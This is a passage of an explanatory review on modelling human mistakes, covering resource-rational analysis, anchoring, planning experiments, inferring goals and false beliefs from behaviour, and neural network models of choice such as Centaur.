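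If this is right, goal-based prediction could still work. A predictor would add the cost of thinking to the agent's goal, work out the best way to think, and see which mistakes follow. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out this approach in *Resource-rational analysis* (2019). They start from the problem that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any observation. Requiring a mechanism to make good use of limited resources leaves fewer candidates. Lieder (2020) traces the idea to "bounded optimality", a standard that AI researchers developed for computer programs in the 1990s.

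### The value of a computation

A resource-rational agent thinks in whatever way maximizes

expected payoff of the chosen action − total cost of thinking

The value of a computation is what one more step of thought adds to this total. In the simplest version, the agent acts right after the step:

value of a step = expected payoff of the best option after the step − expected payoff of the best option now − cost of the step

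Suppose one route gives 5 points and another has a hidden payoff that is equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10. The hidden payoff averages 0, so an agent that doesn't look should take the known route. Looking improves the choice only if the hidden payoff is 10, which happens a quarter of the time and gains 5 points, so looking is worth 1.25 points before subtracting any penalty for it. If the penalty is 2 points, the agent should not look, and will take the worse route whenever the hidden payoff is 10. In those cases, the noisy-rational rule, applied to the actual payoffs, would make the better route the more likely choice.

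An agent that evaluates only one step of thinking at a time can undervalue thinking. If the known route is worth 15 and the other has two hidden payoffs like the one above, revealing just one of them can't justify switching, but revealing both can, because both might be 10. A fully optimal agent takes such combinations into account.

### Anchoring

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Their estimates were too close to the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

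Stopping early can be the best policy. Suppose an estimate starts 40 units off, each step of adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the agent loses one point for each unit of final error and some points for each step. After n steps the error is 40 × 0.8ⁿ. Another step is worth taking as long as a fifth of the remaining error is more than the points lost by taking the step.

| Steps | Remaining error | Total cost at 1 point per step | Total cost at 4 points per step |
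| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 20.4 | **32.4** |
| 10 | 4.3 | **14.3** | 44.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 80.5 |

The best stopping point is 10 steps when the penalty is 1 point per step and 4 steps when it is 4 points, so haste should increase the bias. The model also predicts the direction of the error, which the noisy-rational rule cannot do because an estimate 16 units too high is as bad as one 16 units too low.

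Real people don't know how far off their estimate is, or they could correct it. If they choose the number of steps in advance, four steps always leave 41 percent of the initial error, so the bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the truth. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) derives a more realistic version, in which the mind draws a chain of random guesses that starts at the anchor and gradually moves away from it. The best number of guesses can be small enough to leave a bias toward the anchor.

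*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested the prediction about haste. After studying ten earlier bus departures, participants saw when a commuter reached the stop and predicted when the commuter's bus would leave. Depending on the condition, they lost 30 points for each second they took, 10 points for each unit of error, both or neither. In the first experiment, the researchers inferred each person's anchor from the pattern of predictions. In the second, they supplied an anchor by asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time. The table shows how much of the distance from the anchor to the correct answer people covered, on average.

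| Condition | Own anchor (24 people) | Supplied anchor (43 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither time nor error costs points | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Only error costs points | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Only time costs points | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both cost points | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted least when they lost points only for time and most when they lost points only for error, as the theory predicts. But even the group that adjusted most covered only 57.8 percent of the distance to the actual departure time. Part of this shortfall isn't bias, because the researchers drew each departure time at random and even the best possible predictor could not have matched it exactly. But this randomness doesn't explain why people predicted departures about two minutes later when given a high anchor than when given a low one.

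The third row also fits the theory poorly. When people lose points only for taking time, the best policy is to click anywhere immediately, yet they still adjusted. They may care about being right even when it earns them nothing, but then the points don't capture everything that matters to them, and the modeler has to infer the rest.

### Planning when each look is visible

Researchers usually can't see which options a person considered. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, Griffiths and Lieder, 2022) made this visible with a game in which a cartoon spider takes three steps through a web, gaining or losing 5 or 10 points at each stop. Each payoff was hidden until the participant clicked on it, and each click came with a three-second wait.

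The optimal model chose clicks to maximize the expected payoff of the route minus a penalty per click, fitted to each person. The researchers compared it with 48 other models, each combining an order of search with rules for ending the search early, such as stopping at the first route that seems good enough.

In the first experiment, 95 people earned an average of 0.92 points per round less than the highest expected score for the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. The optimal model best fit the behavior of 45 people. Another 41 were best fit by a version of best-first search, which always explores the route that looks most promising so far. Best-first search is nearly optimal in that game, so the researchers could not tell which of these strategies people were using.

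The next experiment changed where the large payoffs were. When they were all at the start of the routes, the best strategy was to check the first stop on each route, and when they were all at the end, it was to follow one route to its last stop before trying another. People changed their clicking accordingly. Across four experiments, the optimal model predicted clicks better than every rival in seven of the eight environments.

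The optimal model also failed to predict that people would mostly work forward from the start when they could click on any stop in any order, even where working forward had no advantage under the model. Callaway and colleagues then added a preference for looking forward to the model. In the last experiment, where people planned a road trip and looked up hotel prices, the optimal model ranked first only with this addition.

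These results are about what people examined, not whether they chose badly. They predict mistakes indirectly, because people who haven't uncovered a loss can avoid it only by luck.

### Search in four-in-a-row

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied planning that people do in their heads. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers' model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in line with an empty fourth square. It then follows the line of play that looks best so far and discards moves that look much worse than the best one. It also overlooks some patterns at random, and if it overlooks the wrong one, it can discard a move that wins at once.

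With ten parameters fitted to each of 40 players, the model predicted 40.8 percent of the moves held back from fitting. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that it needed the pattern scores, the search and the oversights to predict people's choices. The model is an example of bounded computation but not of resource-rational analysis, because it stops searching at random rather than when further thought is no longer worth the effort.

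Thirty people who practiced for five sessions gained about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of these to fewer oversights and 36 to deeper planning. In another experiment, estimated planning depth rose when players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns. The increase in oversights is hard to explain if players were making the best use of the extra time.

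In the model's best fit, people plan four to six moves ahead, more than they report. This estimate depends on the assumed stopping rule, and a model that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives a lower estimate for the same moves. Beginners may look ahead much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 238 people to judge the likely outcome of unfamiliar board games before playing them. A model that looks one move ahead and simulates about six games explained 81 percent of the variation in average judgments, close to the most that any model could explain. A model that searches about five moves ahead explained 65 percent and evaluated about 500 times as many positions.

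A larger test found errors that the four-in-a-row model makes but people don't. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) compared the model with a neural network trained to imitate players, using 10.9 million games from a phone app. Fitted once to all players, the model predicted 34.9 percent of moves with a log loss of 2.17 nats, while the network predicted 41.7 percent with a log loss of 1.87. Larger networks would have improved little on this, so 1.87 is a reasonable estimate of the noise ceiling for a predictor that sees only the board.

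The biggest disagreements between the two showed where the model went wrong. It often built an attack instead of blocking an immediate threat, because it had discarded the defensive move before searching. People don't systematically do this. Giving extra weight to the opponent's threats removed about a tenth of the gap in log loss. People also like to open in the upper left corner for no strategic reason, and limits on thinking would not predict that particular corner.

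People do sometimes miss threats for a reason the theory can explain. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* describes players looking for a winning move in endgames of similar games. They concentrated on sequences that their own last move had made possible, which made them overlook the opponent's winning moves. This shortcut sometimes lost them the game, but it did better than the other strategies tested, so it was a sensible way to save effort.

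### Inferring a thinking budget

A predictor can also infer from an agent's behavior how much the agent thinks. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates why this helps, using the example of a maze-solving agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is hard to find, the agent goes to the blue star instead, although the orange one is no farther away than before. The noisy-rational rule can't explain this change, because it depends on each option's value, not on how hard that value is to discover.

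Their method assumes that each agent draws a budget b, the number of steps it will think, from a distribution that belongs to its group:

P(a) = Σ p(b) · P(a given b steps of thinking)

Fitting the model means finding the distribution p(b) that makes the recorded actions most likely. This is practical when an algorithm can stop at any step and still give an answer, because one long run then gives the answer for every shorter budget. The table shows how often the method and the main competing method predicted correctly.

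| Task | Inferred budget | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated agents in mazes | 44% | 20% (noisy-rational) |
| Descriptions of colors, people grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% (noisy-rational) |
| Descriptions of colors, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% (noisy-rational) |
| Chess moves, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% (search with an adjustable pull toward human moves) |

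The researchers built the maze agents to fit the method's assumptions, so the large gain there shows only that the method works when those assumptions are true. In the color task, a speaker describes one of three colors so that a listener can pick it out, and the models had to identify the color from the description. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person will understand the words. A model with no such reasoning already got 83.3 percent right, so accounting for the budget could add little.

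In chess, pure imitation reached 42.1 percent accuracy and a fixed search of 100 steps reached 43.6, so most of the improvement came from searching at all. Inferring the budget added only about half a point. The inferred budgets are still informative, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, although the model had no built-in assumption about the direction of these effects. Jacob and colleagues did not report accuracy on blunders separately.

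### Can a cost of thinking explain any mistake?

Whenever people depart from the optimal strategy, a modeler can add a penalty that makes the departure optimal, as Callaway and colleagues did to account for people's preference for looking forward. If modelers could always do this, the theory could explain any mistake after the fact but would not help predict mistakes. A catalogue of subtraction bugs with no limit on its length would have the same problem.

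The best reply is to find a constraint in one task and use it to predict behavior in another. The forward preference partly passed this test. It came from one experiment and improved predictions in the next, but the researchers fitted its strength again. The rival heuristics were also more flexible, with three to nine parameters each, while the optimal model had one main parameter, the cost of a click. The theory is harder to defend where nobody has measured the costs separately, as with the people who kept adjusting their estimates when errors carried no penalty.

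Finding the best way to think can also be much harder than the task itself. The spider has only eight routes, but there are over four billion possible patterns of revealed payoffs, and an optimal thinker needs to know what to do next in each. People don't work this out during the game. Callaway and colleagues suggest that they learn good strategies from experience, but acknowledge that nobody understands how they could learn so quickly. The simple shortcut of valuing one look at a time did not explain it, because a model using that shortcut generally predicted people's clicks poorly.

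Even if people can learn the optimal strategy without calculating it, the predictor still has to calculate it. That is feasible for a small web but not for chess, which is one reason models of larger games fit or infer how much players think instead of deriving it.

Some biases also persist when thinking takes little effort and people are paid to be accurate. Lieder (2017) recounts in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that such payments had usually failed to reduce the bias from supplied anchors. Joseph Simmons and colleagues later found that payments do reduce it if people know in which direction to adjust. This is a reasonable defense of anchoring as a rational use of limited thinking, since more effort is worth little to someone who might be adjusting the wrong way. But it explains the bias by what people know as well as by how much effort thinking takes.

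Kramnik's blunder is harder to explain as resource-rational, because checking for mate in one would have taken a world champion almost no effort and could have saved the game. The explanation works only if he saw no point in checking, which is a claim about his beliefs rather than about how much thinking he could do.

### How much still follows from the goal

In the anchoring example, the goal and the effort each step takes determine how long a person thinks, but not that the person starts from the anchor or that each step removes a fifth of the error. Suppose the person instead averaged independent, unbiased guesses that were typically 40 units off. Four guesses would bring the typical error down to 20, and the average would be too high as often as too low. The person would then show no bias toward the anchor, even with the same goal and the same effort per step.

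So the modeler has to specify the agent's mental operations, and much of the model's ability to predict a specific mistake comes from that choice. Someone who knows only what the agent wants and how much it loses by thinking longer can't tell which way the estimate will be wrong. Resource-rational analysis is best understood as a process model in which the agent's goal determines when to use each operation and when to stop. This makes it more useful than a process model alone when conditions change. For example, it can predict that the anchoring bias will grow when the agent loses more by taking time, without new data on people in a hurry.

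## Telling a false belief from too little thought

Chess players can see the whole board, so a player who overlooks a checkmate has all the facts but failed to work out what follows from them. In everyday life, people also make mistakes because they believe something false. Suppose someone walks to a café on a Monday, when it is closed. They may believe that it is open, or they may know that it closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, but have left home without connecting the two facts.

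### An optimizer with a wrong fact

Suppose coffee is worth 10 points to this person and each minute of walking subtracts 1. The closed café is 4 minutes away, an open one is 9 minutes away, and the person has time to try only one. Given the true opening hours, going to the nearer café is worth −4 points and going to the farther one is worth 1. A person who thinks the nearer café is open expects going there to be worth 6.

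With β = 1, the noisy-rational rule gives the walk to the closed café a probability of 0.7 percent if the predictor uses the true hours, and 99.3 percent if it uses the hours the person believes. Using the person's belief reduces the log loss from 5 nats to less than 0.01. An optimizer with the same false belief would make the same mistake by the same route. A predictor that knows what the person believes can therefore predict errors of this kind from the person's goals, without any theory of how the person thinks.

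A false belief, like a penalty on thinking, can explain almost any mistake after the fact, so it should also predict other behavior, such as the agent suggesting to a friend that they meet at the café.

If the person knows the hours, a predictor who assumes they plan optimally will expect them to go to the farther café, and will be wrong. The predictor then has to model how the person thinks. Perhaps they stop planning once they have thought of the nearest place. Someone who plans this way might also walk to the bank on a public holiday, a mistake we would not predict from a false belief about one café.

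It is not always clear whether a mistake comes from a false belief or from too little thought. A person whose memory of the opening hours has faded fits neither description well, and neither does someone who forgets a step in a routine task.

### What one walk reveals

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should change the odds between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × P(walk if false belief) / P(walk if too little thought)

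Suppose an observer is initially 60 percent confident in the false-belief explanation, and the walk is 90 percent likely under each explanation. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the observer is still 60 percent confident after seeing the walk.

Now suppose a phone call brings the person home before they reach the café, so they learn nothing from the trip. The table uses invented probabilities to show what the observer could learn the following Monday.

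| What changes before the second walk | Chance of going to the closed café: false belief | Chance of going: too little thought | Confidence in false belief if they go | Confidence if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A friend mentions the hours on Sunday | 20% | 80% | 27% | 86% |
| They have ten spare minutes to plan | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |

The friend's remark about the hours corrects a false belief but tells a forgetful planner nothing new. Extra time to think helps only the forgetful planner. The friend should make the remark on Sunday, because at the door on Monday it would also remind someone who already knew the hours.

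Watching more walks does not help if nothing changes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a version of this for users of AI systems. If a user's bias is constant, an observer who sees only actions can never distinguish that user from an unbiased one in a suitably different environment. The observer can tell them apart with a limited number of interventions that make the user fail. The problem is different when mistakes fade as the agent learns to act well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring what they want, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

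### Inferring goals from failed plans

An observer often doesn't know what the person wants either. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers goals, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. Its agents follow the noisy-rational rule, but they calculate value from their own beliefs and divide a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. Yet it prefers $110 in 31 days, valued at $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, valued at $3.23. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100. Only some of the model's agents foresee such reversals and avoid temptation.

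One of their examples closely resembles the café example. A person takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one that passes a doughnut shop. They may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The route is evidence of a liking for noodles only if they thought the noodle shop was open, so the model has to infer the belief and the preference together.

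Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words, and 31 others to explain one that ended at the doughnut shop. In both cases, the model and the participants agreed on the three most likely explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the person knew the facts and had chosen the vegetarian café before, and they rated temptation highest.

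In a third experiment, 50 people judged the preference of someone who ate doughnuts twice and went to the vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the café, and a narrow majority of participants, 54 percent, also chose the café. Counting the visits would have favored the doughnuts.

These agents plan all the way to the end, so the model cannot represent someone who knows the café's hours and leaves without thinking. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models that kind of failure. Its agent draws a random limit on how many situations it will consider, searches up to that limit, and acts on whatever partial plan it has found. It searches again when the plan runs out. The search favors situations that seem closest to the goal, with some randomness. Because the noise is in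 the planning rather than in each action, a bad plan can produce a series of related mistakes.

To infer the agent's goal, a program keeps many guesses, each combining a possible goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit and extends their plans when necessary. This also saves computation, because the program never has to find the best plan for every possible goal. In a maze with about 100,000 possible states, it averaged 0.9 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard method based on the noisy-rational rule.

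In that maze, an agent wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. An agent that uses its only key to get closer to a gem may find a second locked door in the way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's guesses about such agents with those of eight people who watched ten routes, six of which were inefficient or failed. The program's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's guesses, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rational method, even though the researchers gave that method the routes in advance to help it find solutions. They also tested the program on routes taken by five real people. Three-quarters of the way through, its top guess was correct 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in a task with five possible goals.

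### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended this model and tested it on more people. Their agent can make a mistake in its plan, slip while carrying it out, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. They compared the model with versions that lacked one kind of mistake and with the noisy-rational rule.

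In the first experiment, 18 people (after exclusions) watched 16 routes through the maze and repeatedly guessed which gem the agent wanted. On one route, the agent wasted a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. People became confident that it wanted the red gem, although it could no longer get there. The full model made the same inference, while the noisy-rational model shifted toward the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. Across all the routes, the full model's guesses correlated with people's at 0.88.

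In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Each of the 27 participants saw 10 of 16 sequences. When the agent spelled "cwoer", people immediately recognized it as a misspelling of "cower". The noisy-rational model could not distinguish between "cower" and "power" until the agent corrected the spelling. The full model's inferences had an overall correlation of 0.89 with people's.

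Simpler models sometimes did as well or better. In the maze, models with only action errors fit slightly better when the agent had just taken a few wrong steps. With the blocks, the noisy-rational rule did well even on planning mistakes, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves. An observer needs a model of limited planning mainly when a bad plan has lasting consequences.

Alanqary and colleagues also fitted each model's settings separately to every sequence to match people as closely as possible, so all the correlations look better than they would on new sequences. They designed the mistakes themselves, so the experiments are good evidence about how people interpret mistakes but weaker evidence about which mistakes people make.

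### Why behavior cannot fix both the goal and the flaw

All these models begin with assumptions about what agents might want and how they might fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observers cannot do without such assumptions. They suppose that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer then tries to divide this behavior, π, into a reward function R, which says how much the person values each action, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior:

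p(R) = π

For any R, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. So if the observer assumes nothing about the planner, even complete knowledge of behavior puts no limit on what the person might want. The walk to the closed café fits all of these accounts:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
| --- | --- |
| Coffee | Sensibly, apart from a false belief or too little thought |
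| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever the result |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing what they do | By always picking the worst action |

The last three seem absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd theories in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account has to contain enough information to generate the person's behavior, and the absurd ones need hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. A sensible account also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible account gives another account of about the same length, in which the person hates coffee and is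 bad at avoiding it.

All these accounts predict the same behavior, so the observer can still predict what the person will do but can't prove that the walk was a mistake. The result also applies to the café tests, since a ten-minute wait separates a false belief from too little thought only if the observer assumes that the person wants coffee.

More observations of behavior cannot remove this need for assumptions, but some assumptions are easy to defend, such as that chess players nearly always want to win. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists made a similar assumption about professional tennis players and placed some restrictions on the form of their beliefs. The economists could then infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs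 match the facts, which would rule out a false belief about the café from the start.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. The paper's own method learns the connection between behavior and goals from examples in which the researchers already know the goal.

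Evidence about how a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but they would still have to interpret what they found.

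### What past behavior reveals about new situations

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's result knows what the person would do in every situation. Real observers have seen only some situations. Someone who has watched a person visit a café only when it was open may not know what that person will do when it is closed. Bellot and colleagues calculated how much an observer can learn from past behavior in such cases. They assume that an agent maximizes its expected payoff, that the observer can measure this payoff, and that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. They allow the agent to hold any beliefs about other environments that are consistent with its experience in that one.

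The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40 percent of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then has to treat people who take a second drug that puts everyone at this blood pressure.

The AI has no experience of what the drug would do to the other 60 percent. It might believe treatment 1 would work for anywhere from none to all of them, so it could estimate an overall success rate anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. For treatment 0, the range is 20 to 80 percent. The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though the AI is a perfect optimizer with a known goal.

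The observer could predict the AI's choice better if the AI had more experience of the relevant condition. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had that blood pressure and the success rates stayed the same, treatment 1's lowest possible rate would be above treatment 0's highest, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Observing the AI in several environments or knowing more about what causes what also narrows the possibilities. But if the AI knows that something affecting blood pressure has changed and doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out either treatment from its past behavior.

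Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. In the original example, the AI could believe that treatment 1 is at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0. This limit rises to 55 points if the AI's beliefs about the original environment can be slightly wrong, and to 64 points if the AI pursues a substitute for the patient's health that is favorable at least 90 percent of the time when the patient is healthy. If nobody knows how the substitute relates to health, the observer learns nothing.

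One way to allow for bounded agents is to assume that an agent reliably rejects an option only when another is better by some margin. This describes an agent that cannot distinguish between nearly equal options, but not a person who knows a café is closed and goes there anyway, because the open café is clearly better by that person's own standards. Predicting that mistake still requires a model of how the person plans.

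## Neural networks trained on psychology experiments, from gambles to Centaur

A process model starts with someone's idea of how people think, for example that a child swaps digits or that a planner stops at the nearest café. Researchers can also start by recording thousands of decisions. They then train a neural network to predict the decisions and compare it with existing theories to see what the theories leave out. Kuperwajs and colleagues did this for four-in-a-row. Others have done it for gambles, simple games and, with a language model called Centaur, 160 psychology experiments at once.

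### Gambles

Suppose someone can have $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100. The coin toss pays more on average, $50, but many people would take the $40. Expected utility theory explains this by replacing each payoff x with a subjective value u(x). If u is the square root, the $40 is worth 6.3 and the coin toss only 5. Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a subjective weight π(p), so that a gamble is worth

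V = Σ π(p) · u(x)

If small probabilities get too much weight, the theory can explain why people buy lottery tickets.

Theorists had proposed many formulas for u and π. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) instead used neural networks to learn the best shape for each, and the noisy-rational rule to turn the values into probabilities of choice. It then loosened the constraints on the networks. One network could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but still computed each gamble's value separately. The least constrained network could use any pattern in the two gambles together.

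This took far more data than psychologists had. The new dataset, choices13k, covers more than 13,000 pairs of gambles offered to people online. Peterson and colleagues analyzed 9,831 of them, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

| Model | How often it predicted the majority's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility, with u learned | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with u and π learned | 82.3% |
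| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |

The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Most of this effect came from the other gamble's payoffs rather than its probabilities. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 other published theories, and none did better than prospect theory.

Prospect theory did worst on two kinds of problem. In the first, a likely loss competed with a very uncertain gamble. In the second, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. For example, one gamble might pay $10 or $12 and the other $8 or $9. The noisy-rational rule predicts that people will choose the worse gamble more often when the two are closer in value. For these problems, the last model in the table, the mixture of theories, instead gives the worse gamble the same small probability of being chosen however close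 the two are. For other problems, it uses the features of both gambles to choose a blend of two utility functions and two probability weightings. It predicted about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data.

Some of what the networks learned may be specific to people who answer online surveys. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on laboratory experiments with 446 people. Its predictions of the percentage of people who would choose a gamble were typically off by about 7 points for new laboratory problems and 17 points for choices13k. The online participants in choices13k chose more randomly, especially when one gamble was plainly better. The paper explained more than half of the discrepancy by assuming that some of them guessed and the rest were less consistent than people in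 the laboratory. So the fixed error rate in the mixture of theories may partly measure how many people were not paying attention.

The reasons people give for their choices also support the finding that they judge gambles in context. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used language models to classify these reasons and found that they varied mainly with the structure of the problem and less from person to person.

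### Finding where a theory fails

Comparing a theory directly with what people did is an unreliable way to find its failures, because results vary by chance. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that 70 percent of people will choose gamble A, and 16 people face the problem. About 7 percent of the time, 8 or fewer of them will choose A. Across 10,000 such problems, around 700 would wrongly look like failures of the theory.

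A network trained on all the problems can help separate misses due to chance from real failures of the theory. If the network also predicts 50 percent for this problem, based on what people did in similar ones, the theory is probably missing something. If it predicts 70 percent, the 8 out of 16 was probably luck. Researchers can then sort the problems by the gap between the network's prediction and the theory's, and look for what the problems with the largest gaps have in common.

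Researchers still have to explain the gap between the network and the theory. Peterson and colleagues had to come up with the idea that people use different strategies for different problems. The network also has to predict better than the theory, and with datasets of the size psychologists used to collect, the theories did better.

### Games against another player

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to games in which two players each choose between two options without knowing the other's choice. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

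| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You play A | 40, 5 | 10, 15 |
| You play B | 20, 5 | 20, 15 |

The other player always earns more from D, so you should expect D and play B. B and D are the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Someone who doesn't think about the other player's payoffs might treat C and D as equally likely. A then seems worth 25 on average and B only 20, so this person plays A and gets 10. Economists call this level-1 reasoning. A level-2 player expects the other to reason at level 1, and so on.

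Zhu and colleagues collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people in 2,416 games. Participants did not see any results until the end, so they could not improve by trial and error. The researchers scored each theory by its completeness, with random guessing at 0 percent and a neural network trained on the same games at 100 percent. The network stands in for the noise ceiling, so a theory could in principle score above 100. Nash equilibrium was 24 percent complete. A theory that combined level-1 reasoning, the noisy-rational rule and a dislike of risk reached 82 percent.

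That theory used the same settings for every game. When Zhu and colleagues used networks to set the depth of reasoning and the amount of noise separately for each game, completeness rose to 97 percent. It was 96 percent when everyone reasoned at level 2 and only the noise varied, both in players' own choices and in the choices they expected from each other. So the form of the theory was mostly right, but β should vary between games.

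The researchers then identified which features of a game made people's choices noisier, including the number of steps of reasoning it required and how difficult the trade-offs were. They combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In games the index rated as more complex, the difference in payoffs had less influence on what people chose. People also took longer and felt less sure in these games, though these correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24.

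Like blunder potential in chess, the index predicts when people will make mistakes. But a game with two options has only one wrong choice, so a model that predicts how often people err has predicted the whole error distribution. The same is true of choices between two gambles, so these studies are an easier test than chess or arithmetic.

### Centaur

Each of these networks works for only one kind of problem. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wanted one model for any experiment that could be described in words. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments on memory, learning, planning, decisions under risk and other topics, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They turned every session into a transcript containing the instructions and, for each trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and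 what happened next.

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total, which they trained on the transcripts. This further training is called fine-tuning. They scored the model only on predicting the participants' responses, so training did not reward it for reproducing the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor. The result, Centaur, is an imitation model. Before each prediction, it reads everything the participant has seen and done so far in the experiment.

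The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives log loss in nats.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized cognitive models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A changed story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A changed structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
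| A new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The specialized models are theories that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur outperformed them in all but one of the experiments compared. Its loss of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to people's actual responses, compared with about 57 percent for the specialized models, whose loss was 0.56.

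This comparison puts the specialized models at a disadvantage, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and then use it to predict that person's other choices. Here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, whereas Centaur could infer a person's habits from their earlier choices in the transcript.

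Binz and colleagues tested the changed story with a task in which people learn which of two vehicles tends to lead to treasure. The vehicles were spaceships in Psych-101 and magic carpets in the test. They tested the changed structure with a task in which people chose among three options with unknown rewards. This was a modest change, because Psych-101 includes similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The specialized model still did only slightly better than assigning equal probability to each option, which would score 1.10.

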